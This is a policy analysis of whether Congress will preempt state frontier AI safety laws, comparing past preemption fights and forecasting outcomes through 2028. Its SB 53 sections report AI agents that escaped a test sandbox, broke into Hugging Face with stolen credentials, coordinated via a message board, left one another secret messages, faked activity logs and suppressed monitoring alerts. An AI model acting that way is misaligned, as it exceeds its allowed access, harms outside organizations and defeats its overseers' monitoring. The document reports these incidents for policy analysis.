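Data breach disclosure laws brought the public a modest benefit. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average. Notices come after the data is stolen, so they can limit the damage, but they can prevent breaches only by giving companies a reason to avoid embarrassment. Reports of critical AI incidents have the same limitation.

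### The five cases compared

| Case | What prompted federal action | Form of preemption | Fate of existing state rules | Strength of the federal substitute | Years until it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lending | State laws against predatory loans | Agency rule exempting national banks and their subsidiaries | No longer applied to those banks; still applied to independent lenders | Much weaker until Dodd-Frank | Ten, to the 2014 duty to check that borrowers can repay |
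| Commercial email | California's consent rule, weeks before it took effect | Ceiling in a statute, with an exception for deception | The consent rule never took effect; rules on deception survived | Weaker than California's | In force at once, but did little to stop spam |
| Food labels | Vermont's label | Ceiling in a statute | Ended after four weeks | Weaker, but nationwide | Five and a half to mandatory labels; courts later rejected parts of the rule |
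| Chemicals | State laws and a federal law that barely worked | Case by case, once the EPA acts; a pause on new rules during review | Older rules survived | Stronger than the old federal law | About eight to the first rules; many others are late |
| Data breaches | No general federal action | None | All survived, and states strengthened them | None, except in some sectors | California's law applied from 2003; all states had one by 2018 |

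### Patterns across the cases

A state law that would force companies to change a national product or practice can push Congress to act quickly. Congress debated spam and food labels for years, then passed a law on each within weeks of a state deadline. The New York and Illinois frontier laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but they put much less pressure on developers, who already comply with similar rules in California. A state ban on risky releases would be closer to California's spam law and Vermont's food-label law.

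The length of any gap in protection depended on when the federal law displaced state rules and when its own duties began. CAN-SPAM's main duties were in the statute itself, so they applied from the day it preempted state law. The food-label law removed Vermont's rule immediately and left an agency to write the replacement. For chemicals, Congress avoided a gap by keeping state restrictions in force until a federal decision took effect. The FRONTIER Act falls between CAN-SPAM and the food-label law, because it states most of its duties in the text but delays the largest ones for a year. Its sponsors could close that gap by following the chemicals law and displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

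When federal law displaced existing state rules, it was weaker than the strictest of them. This pattern may not hold for AI, because the FRONTIER Act would require more than the states do on several points, including an outside assessment of whether safeguards are adequate. Chemical regulation is a more relevant precedent for such a bill, since Congress imposed demanding duties and the agency fell years behind.

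States did not easily regain the protections they lost. Congress restored some state power over banks six years after the OCC's exemption, but only after a financial crisis. It has not restored California's consent rule for email or Vermont's power to label food. State net neutrality laws survived because the agency that tried to displace them lacked the authority.

### How famous cases can mislead

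These fights are well known partly because one side lost something and complained. When a federal ceiling works well, few people remember that states once had their own rules. For example, Congress passed the nutrition labeling law in 1990, and by 1994 most packaged food carried a detailed panel in a standard format, which was more than most states had ever required. A sample with more laws of this kind would probably make federal ceilings look better.

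The choice of cases also favors the states because four of the five began with states that had passed laws strong enough to worry an industry, and in the fifth, on data breaches, all fifty states eventually acted. On many subjects, most states do nothing, so even a weak federal rule is an improvement for nearly everyone. Data privacy makes the states look worse than breach notices do. As with breach notices, Congress has not passed a general privacy law, but many Americans still live in states without one.

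Only the studies of lending and data breaches tried to measure what happened to people. They could because defaults and identity theft are common, and because the rules differed between lenders or between states. AI catastrophes have so far been too rare to count, and a developer that follows one state's law tends to behave the same way everywhere. If Congress displaced the frontier laws and safety got worse, researchers would have to look for earlier signs, such as less detailed safety plans or incidents that companies no longer reported.

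## What the state rules do for safety and what would be lost

Such signs are scarce so far, because only California's SB 53 has been in force, and for just eleven months. But the law had an early test in 2026, when AI models repeatedly escaped from their developers' test environments and broke into other organizations' computers. State officials said the law did not require a report of the best-known case.

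*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard, the law's first year should be judged by how much officials and the public learned because of it.

### What changed after SB 53 took effect

Most of the largest developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all promised to publish one. SB 53 made the commitments in those frameworks enforceable.

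The documents still vary in usefulness. The xAI framework that Bullock criticized gives much less information than its competitors' frameworks typically do. A detailed framework might name the test a developer will run to see whether a model can help with biological weapons, the score that would trigger extra safeguards and the person who can stop a release, while a brief one might promise only "appropriate measures". The detailed framework is more useful to the public, but it also gives the state more promises to enforce, so a developer worried about penalties has a reason to write less. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

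The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned a specific promise of this kind. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The safeguards depended on whether the model could work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him, Fortune reported. The attorney general has announced no penalty over the release, but SB 53 made the alleged broken promise a possible violation of law.

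Companies can still retreat from their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 permits this as long as the developer publishes the new version and explains the change.

Nobody outside the companies routinely checks whether they keep the promises that remain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

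The whistleblower protections are harder to judge. No retaliation case under SB 53 has become public, but the law may have discouraged retaliation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of protected workers. Much of the dissent in 2026 was public. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, which differs from giving the state confidential information about a particular danger.

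### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, might have the answers to their test, and used stolen credentials to break in.

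The models were running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

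At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one hurt nobody.

It is less clear whether the law's deception category applies. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on an investigation of the agents' behavior. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring.

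If the deception also demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The company could argue that cheating on a test, even by alarming means, falls far short of a catastrophe. The state official answered before the investigators published, so that answer does not settle the question.

The public does not know whether OpenAI filed a report, because California keeps such reports confidential. The state's first anonymized summary, due in 2027, may show whether companies reported any incidents.

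Even a broader reporting rule would have made little difference to this attack. The deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening. It told the public within days of finding out, probably sooner than a 15-day rule would have required it to tell the state. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to warn the victim, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself.

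A broader rule would matter more when a company does not disclose an incident. OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public did not know until Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI later admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### Which incidents the rules would cover

The table applies California's definition and the FRONTIER Act's to five cases. It assumes that each model used enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

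| Incident in 2026 | Report required by SB 53? | Report required by the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher asks an early Anthropic Mythos model to escape a sandbox, and it does | No | Probably not, because the researcher asked for the escape |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | No, unless someone was hurt or the agents deceived OpenAI | Probably, as a loss of control |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | The state said no; the faked logs make it arguable | Yes, as a loss of control |
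| Anthropic models break into outside systems during security tests | No | Probably, as a loss of control |
| OpenAI finds that agents it uses internally can suppress monitoring alerts | Possibly, if they did so deceptively and this raised catastrophic risk | Possibly, as deception or a loss of control |

In the Anthropic cases, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, the developer had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined. The deception category therefore would not apply, and without an injury, the loss-of-control category would not apply either.

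The monitoring case may be the best candidate for a report under existing state law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the case in early October. The agents were in use inside the company, so OpenAI could not easily rely on the exclusion for evaluations. It would still matter whether the agents had deceived anyone or had simply used permissions they should not have had.

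The FRONTIER Act would cover more of these cases because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. If it displaced SB 53's incident rule, the public would gain a stronger one. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model that was pursuing its assigned task.

If every failure had to be reported, a state office with a handful of staff could miss a dangerous incident among hundreds of trivial ones. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. Its examples range from unauthorized access to an Australian government health database to bypassing a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. California's emergency office told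 Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A legislature could ask for prompt reports when a model enters somebody else's system and a quarterly list of lesser failures.

California is already considering changes to its AI safety rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement from SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, and its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

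New York's and Illinois's reporting rules have the same injury requirement as California's, so a federal freeze with no replacement would eliminate few reports that companies must file today. It would do much more harm by stopping states from closing a gap they have just discovered.

### How California investigated

The attorney general learned about the 80 losses of control through the investigation that led to November's lawsuit against OpenAI. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

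Whoever is right, the state was still trying to obtain a full list almost four months after OpenAI's announcement. A reporting requirement would have saved it much of that time.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers risky. The caption of his complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Both apply to every kind of business, so most federal preemption proposals would leave them in force. The state's most serious action against a frontier developer could therefore probably continue even if Congress displaced SB 53.

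The published frameworks could still make such suits easier to win. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. When the law requires a company to publish its policies, a prosecutor can compare the company's conduct with that fixed text. If publication were voluntary, a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Private groups are also using general law. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups are suing five frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, under the Unfair Competition Law. They can't sue for penalties under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs ask for a court order, but only if they have lost money or property, which may be hard to show.

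Much of what the public knows about the agents' behavior comes from METR and Redwood, which could investigate only because OpenAI let them. The company limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At its request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will see unredacted material and assess internal controls, which is much closer to what OpenAI excluded.

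### Models below the computing threshold

All these duties depend on the 10^26 threshold, which is becoming a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, had used fewer than 10^26 training operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders may have assumed that the laws covered models that in fact fell below the threshold.

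The main cause is better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations to reach a given level of capability could reach it a year later with 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Developers will probably use some of the saved compute to train more capable models, and the largest of those may exceed the threshold. But older capabilities, including dangerous ones, will take less and less compute to reproduce.

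A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training one model above the computing threshold. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one such model, so it would remain a frontier developer even if its next ten models were smaller. A new company that built an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the state laws, whatever its revenue. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would not change this, because it applies only to companies that have crossed the computing threshold.

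For a covered company with a model below the threshold, the effect depends on the duty:

- **Ownership statements** concern the company, so they apply regardless of which models it sells.
- **Whistleblower protection** also depends on the employer's status, although the employee's disclosure must still concern a catastrophic risk.
- **Safety frameworks** come from the company but have to cover only its frontier models. Illinois's audit, which checks compliance with the framework and disclosure duties, has the same limit.
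- **Summaries of internal-use risk** cover a large developer's use of "its frontier models", in the words of the California Legislature. A company could run thousands of agents on a smaller model without including them.
- **Transparency reports** accompany each new frontier model, so a smaller model needs none.
- **Incident reports** depend on the model involved. If a smaller model escaped and somebody died, the developer might not have to report it.

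Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The definition counts the computing power used for a model's original training and later modifications, but it does not mention the computing power used for the larger model whose answers it was trained on.

Federal law could make the problem harder to fix, because the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives requires them to consider gains in efficiency, even though such gains are a reason to lower the threshold. It also requires a review every two years, but only to decide whether to increase the thresholds. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

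California's system is more flexible because its Department of Technology can recommend a new definition to the Legislature, which can move the threshold in either direction. A better rule would impose the duties on companies that spend heavily on AI and cover all their most capable general-purpose models. Defining "most capable" would be harder than counting operations, but a dangerous model would still be covered if a new method let a company train it with fewer operations.

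### The order against Fable 5

The federal government has already acted against a particular model without a frontier statute. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic had no practical way to apply that restriction to a public product, so, as Bullock explains, the order effectively required the company to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone.

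No state frontier law gives officials that power. California could have punished Anthropic for breaking its own framework, but it could not have ordered the model off the market. People who think the states offer too little protection can reasonably cite the June order as evidence that only federal power is enough in an emergency.

But the order is a poor substitute for the state duties. Officials can't act on a danger they don't know about, and Bullock describes a government that was apparently caught by surprise. He also criticizes the lack of due process for Anthropic. The attack on Hugging Face began with an unreleased model that American staff were testing internally, and a restriction on foreign access would do little in such a case.

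### What would remain without state duties

If Congress displaced the state duties without adding its own, the strongest remaining rules would be European. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026).

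Those rules could replace some of what SB 53 does, because a developer that sells one model worldwide would still have to assess its risks for the EU. But a company could withhold a model from Europe, and American officials would have no right to the confidential reports. It is also unclear how well the act covers models during testing. The Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over the 2026 break-ins, according to Reuters (December 2026), but some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing (The Next Web, October 2026).

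The federal alternatives are mostly voluntary. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The June 2026 executive order added a program, led by the National Security Agency, to assess models' hacking abilities before release, but developers can decline to take part. These reviews can draw on classified knowledge that no state has. They could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if the reviewers had seen the unreleased models before OpenAI began its own test.

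Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that President Trump has since proposed a self-regulatory safety framework, which companies had begun to adopt by October. Duball also cites reports of a likely FTC investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The FTC could act against false safety claims, but it would have to learn about them first.

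Lawsuits would also remain. At least eight states besides California are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) dates from 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. These suits may lead to better safeguards, but most begin after someone has been hurt. California's nuisance claim instead treats the danger itself as a wrong, but no court has yet ruled on that theory for AI testing.

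| State duty | Closest substitute | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Voluntary frameworks and European rules | The duty to keep a public version and follow it |
| Explain changes to the framework | None in the United States | Public notice when a company weakens a promise |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Reports that leading developers already publish voluntarily | Little at those companies, more at reluctant ones |
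| Report critical safety incidents | European reports, voluntary disclosure and subpoenas | Prompt notice to American officials of the few incidents the states cover |
| Send officials summaries of internal-use risk | Voluntary briefings | Regular warning of risks from unreleased models |
| Hire an outside auditor, in Illinois from 2028 | Reviews on terms the company accepts | Access that the company cannot refuse |
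| Protect employees who report lawful but dangerous activity | General whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking | Protection when no law has been broken |
| File ownership statements | Securities filings, for public companies | Information about private companies' owners |
| Make no false statements about safety | Consumer protection law | Little, except a penalty written for this purpose |

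The lack of a substitute would matter most for internal use. Customers can test a released model, and researchers can publish what they find, but almost nobody outside the company sees a model that only its staff and its agents use. Suppose a developer assigned an unreleased model to help build its successor and found that the model sometimes switched off monitoring. If the model is above the threshold, SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Without the state rule, the developer could assess the danger and continue without telling any American authority.

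## What is likely to happen through 2028

Developers will keep these duties unless Congress, a court or the states remove them. President Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029, and the Congress elected in November sits from 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029. Almost everything the federal government does to the state frontier laws through 2028 will therefore depend on Trump and the Democratic majorities in the House and Senate.

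### Who can pass a bill and who can stop one

Senate Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 seats, as Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to two colleagues on 19 November. Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, including eleven Republicans, and about 290 in the House.

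Republicans who want a ceiling have a harder task. With 44 senators, they would need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes, and Democratic leaders will choose which bills reach the floor. Republicans also lose control of reconciliation, the budget procedure that lets a bare majority of the Senate pass tax and spending measures, which they tried to use to pass the 2025 moratorium. Each party can now block the other's bills, and the state laws stay in force if Congress deadlocks.

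The veto matters most for a federal floor, because the president wants state AI laws displaced. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any AI bill will have to satisfy an administration that prefers light regulation. That is probably right about a bill that leaves state law alone, but Trump has been less predictable on AI than this suggests. His administration forced a model off the market in June. The same month, he said he would meet AI companies to discuss government stakes in them, according to Roll Call. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was then drafting a bill for the government to own half of each major AI firm.

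### Divisions within the parties

Democrats agree that they should regulate AI but not on how. Within days of the election, the incoming majority was preparing a slew of regulations, according to *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026). Two weeks later, senators were still debating how to set guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

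Hickenlooper wants the next Senate majority leader to have a plan on the first day for supporting outside evaluators, addressing cyberattacks and biological weapons, and considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. He also proposed a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, would instead create a joint House-Senate committee. He would also require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*.

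Hickenlooper's letter does not mention state law. A senator whose main aim is a strong federal evaluation system may accept preemption to get one. House Democrats are divided on that trade. Ted Lieu's commission rejected the June draft, but Lieu told Roll Call that the commission's statement "only speaks for itself" and not for the party's leaders, so other Democrats remain free to negotiate.

Republicans are divided too. Steve Scalise and Ted Cruz want preemption, while Celeste Maloy wants Utah to keep its own powers. In September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Republican senators like Hawley could supply some of the votes Democrats need to end a filibuster, but it is much less likely that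 eleven Republican senators would vote to override a veto by their own president.

A bill can have bipartisan sponsors and still lack broad support. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the June draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed it.

### Public opinion and campaign money

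A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Results like this make it risky for a politician to support preempting state laws without imposing any federal duties. They are less help in choosing between federal minimum standards that states can exceed and federal rules that replace state laws, because people who want safety rules may not care whether a state or Congress writes them.

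Both sides have money to spend. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor a light national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that Brad Carson of ARI helped to found. Members of Congress who take a clear position on preemption can now expect hostile advertisements from one side or the other, which makes it tempting to hold hearings and put off a vote.

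### The defense bill and other bills that must pass

Congressional leaders sometimes attach an unrelated measure to a bill that Congress needs to pass. Republicans tried to pass preemption this way in late 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed.

This year's defense bill is the last good opportunity to preempt state AI laws before Democrats take over. As of 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). None concerns state AI law. The leaders had not yet released the text, so a preemption clause is still possible, but it looks very unlikely. Republicans hold only 53 Senate seats in the outgoing Congress and would need Democratic votes, and Democrats have strong reason to wait until they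 take over in January.

Democratic leaders will control the next two defense bills, which Congress will probably pass in December 2027 and December 2028. They could attach a federal floor for AI safety rules to one of them, and vetoing a bill that authorizes military pay over state AI laws would hurt Trump politically. However, he vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode that veto, its only override of his first term.

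### Five possible outcomes

Four of the outcomes describe what Congress might enact by 1 January 2029, and only one of them can happen:

- **No federal statute** means that Congress passes no law on frontier safety that changes what states may do.
- **A floor** sets federal duties for frontier developers and leaves states free to require more. A statute that says nothing about state law also counts, unless a court finds a conflict.
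- **A narrow trade** displaces state law only on subjects where federal duties are at least as strong.
- **A broad ceiling** displaces state law on other subjects too, or puts weaker federal duties in its place.

The fifth outcome, a court ruling that voids key state duties, could happen alongside any of the others. It counts only if a court order leaves the framework, incident-reporting or audit duty unenforceable in every state that has it. An order against Illinois alone could end the audit duty, but an order against California alone would not end the framework duty, because New York and Illinois would still have it.

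| Outcome | Who must agree | Transparency | Incident reporting | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal statute | Nobody | State frameworks and reports continue | State deadlines continue | Illinois only |
| Floor | The House, 60 senators, and the president or two-thirds of both chambers | Federal minimum, plus stricter state rules | The stricter rule on each point | Probably federal, plus any stricter state audit |
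| Narrow trade | The same | Federal rules replace state ones | Federal rule, probably covering some incidents with no injury | Federal, probably by licensed auditors |
| Broad ceiling | The same, including at least 16 Democratic senators if Republicans hold 44 seats | Whatever federal law requires, which could be little | The same | The Illinois audit ends; a federal one may not replace it |
| Court ruling | A judge, then usually an appeals court | Published risk assessments are most exposed | Probably unaffected | The duty to publish reports is more exposed than the audit itself |

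The probabilities that follow are the author's judgement.

**The chance that Congress enacts no federal statute through 2028 is 45 to 65 percent.** This is the most likely outcome, mainly because it requires no agreement. The president wants to displace state laws, while Trahan now wants to preserve stronger ones, and each side may prefer the present situation to the other's bill. Democrats can tolerate delay while the state laws remain in force, and the presidential campaign will leave little time for a complicated bargain after mid-2028. The best argument for a lower figure is that the 2026 break-ins created pressure to act, and another serious incident could make inaction embarrassing for both parties. This outcome will become considerably more likely if no House or Senate committee has approved a frontier bill by autumn 2027.

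**A federal floor, which would set minimum standards that states could exceed, has an 8 to 22 percent chance of becoming law through 2028.** Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act offer a starting point, and both have or could attract Republican support. The sponsors would need to publish a full text, win over at least four Republican senators and overcome the president's opposition. He might sign the bill if it included something else he wanted, or if Democrats attached it to a defense bill. Early signs would be Republican co-sponsors in the Senate and a White House statement that objected to details of the bill but did not threaten a veto.

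**A narrow trade has a 14 to 30 percent chance.** It is somewhat more likely than a floor because the president could sign it and say he had won a national standard. Democrats could say they had replaced three state laws with stronger federal duties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to these terms, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published proposals of this general kind. Support from the rest of the industry is less certain. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July. The clearest sign of a deal would be a large developer and ARI endorsing the same text. A list of surviving state laws would suggest that the sponsors were serious about keeping the trade narrow.

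**A broad ceiling has a 3 to 14 percent chance of becoming law.** A moratorium like the one in 2025 has almost no chance in a Democratic Congress. The more plausible route is a strict federal bill that also displaces a wide range of state law. Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating such a bill in September. Congress might accept one after an emergency, when members wanted one federal agency in charge. A ceiling could also be added late to a must-pass bill, leaving most members only a few days to read it. The early sign would be a draft that strengthened federal powers but left out a savings clause.

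**The estimated chance of a court ruling that ends a duty everywhere is 5 to 20 percent.** A developer would have to sue, and a judge would have to block enforcement or the state would have to agree to pause it, as Colorado did for xAI. Speech claims are the most likely route. The first important sign will be the Ninth Circuit's decision on California's training-data law, followed by the Supreme Court's decision on whether to hear the Oregon drug-price case. A lawsuit against Illinois in late 2027 would be another sign, since it would give a developer time to seek an order before the first audits. The estimate is fairly low because the ruling must end the duty everywhere, and because companies that have asked for federal audits would look inconsistent if they sued over a state audit.

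Published forecasts give no comparable figures, but they broadly fit these estimates. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not act quickly. Londono sees room for a light-touch bill that can survive a veto, which would fit a narrow trade better than a floor. Bullock expects stronger state laws, which would be possible under a floor or with no federal statute. Those two outcomes have a combined probability of about 70 percent.

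### New state bills in 2027

Most legislatures convene in January, and what officials have already requested is the best guide to their bills. California's new legislature begins a two-year session on 7 December. Its most obvious task is to fix SB 53's incident rule, which the attack on Hugging Face apparently did not trigger because nobody was hurt. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the act, so the industry would find it awkward to oppose every change. SB 53 also directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's definitions each year, beginning by 1 January 2027. A recommendation to lower or replace the computing threshold would give legislators another reason to reopen the law.

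Governor Newsom's order for new safety rules may also lead to a bill, but he leaves office in January and his successor can drop the idea. There is perhaps a 65 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, California will require developers to report at least some losses of control that injure nobody.

New York's oversight office can do part of this by regulation, without a new statute. The governor wants to build on the RAISE Act, and doing so could also revive provisions that the 2026 amendments removed, such as the duty to report stolen model weights even if no one has been hurt.

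Other states will probably copy the existing laws, since a fourth state could reuse most of the text at little extra cost to developers. The chance that at least one more state enacts a frontier law by the end of 2028 is about 75 percent. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models is much less likely, at around 10 percent, unless an AI accident kills or injures many people. New York's governor has already rejected such a ban, and enacting one would give Congress its strongest reason yet to preempt state law.

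### Why states might hold back

A state can weaken its law without repealing it. An attorney general can decline to bring cases, and a regulator can accept reports with little detail. Legislators may also postpone a requirement if they expect Congress to replace it soon. A federal bill that advanced slowly through 2027 and then failed could therefore delay state legislation by a year.

Federal pressure adds to this risk because states still want their share of the leftover broadband money. Industry groups also fight bills one state at a time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association lost its fight against a bill in Connecticut, but stopping a bill in one state committee is easier than passing a federal law that limits how strict state rules can be.

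The Illinois audit is the easiest of the existing duties to delay, because developers have yet to undergo one and can argue that too few qualified auditors exist. There is about a 10 percent chance that the states themselves postpone or remove one of the three core duties before 2029, and the audit accounts for most of that chance.

### The chance that the duties survive

The test is whether, on 1 January 2029, the largest frontier developers have an enforceable duty to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and undergo a yearly independent audit. The duties can come from state law or from federal law that is at least as strong.

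If Congress passes nothing, the duties survive unless the states weaken or repeal them or a court blocks them. With a 90 percent chance of avoiding each of these, the chance that the duties survive is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If Congress sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, the chance rises to 90 percent, because federal duties could replace a state duty that failed. However, the federal duties might not have started by then, and the bill might not require audits.

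A narrow trade gets only 50 percent because its federal duties, though at least as strong on paper as the state ones, might not apply in time. If a bill with the FRONTIER Act's one-year delay became law in mid-2028 and displaced the state laws immediately, developers would have no framework or audit duty at the end of that year. A broad ceiling still gets 25 percent, mostly because it might come with strict federal rules.

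| Outcome | Probability (midpoint estimate) | Chance that all three duties are enforceable | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal statute | 55% | 81% | 44.6% |
| Floor | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Narrow trade | 22% | 50% | 11.0% |
| Broad ceiling | 8% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | | About 71% |

The result is about 71 percent, with a reasonable range of 55 to 85 percent. It measures only whether the duties exist in law, not how well they work. Even if all three duties stay in force, more efficient training could move many of the most capable models below the computing threshold.

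The estimate depends most on the timing of a narrow trade. If the bill kept each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began, as Congress did for chemicals, the chance of survival under a trade might be 90 percent, and the overall chance would rise to about 80 percent. If Congress passed the bill in 2028 and displaced the state laws immediately, the chance under a trade might fall to 20 percent and the overall chance to about 64 percent.

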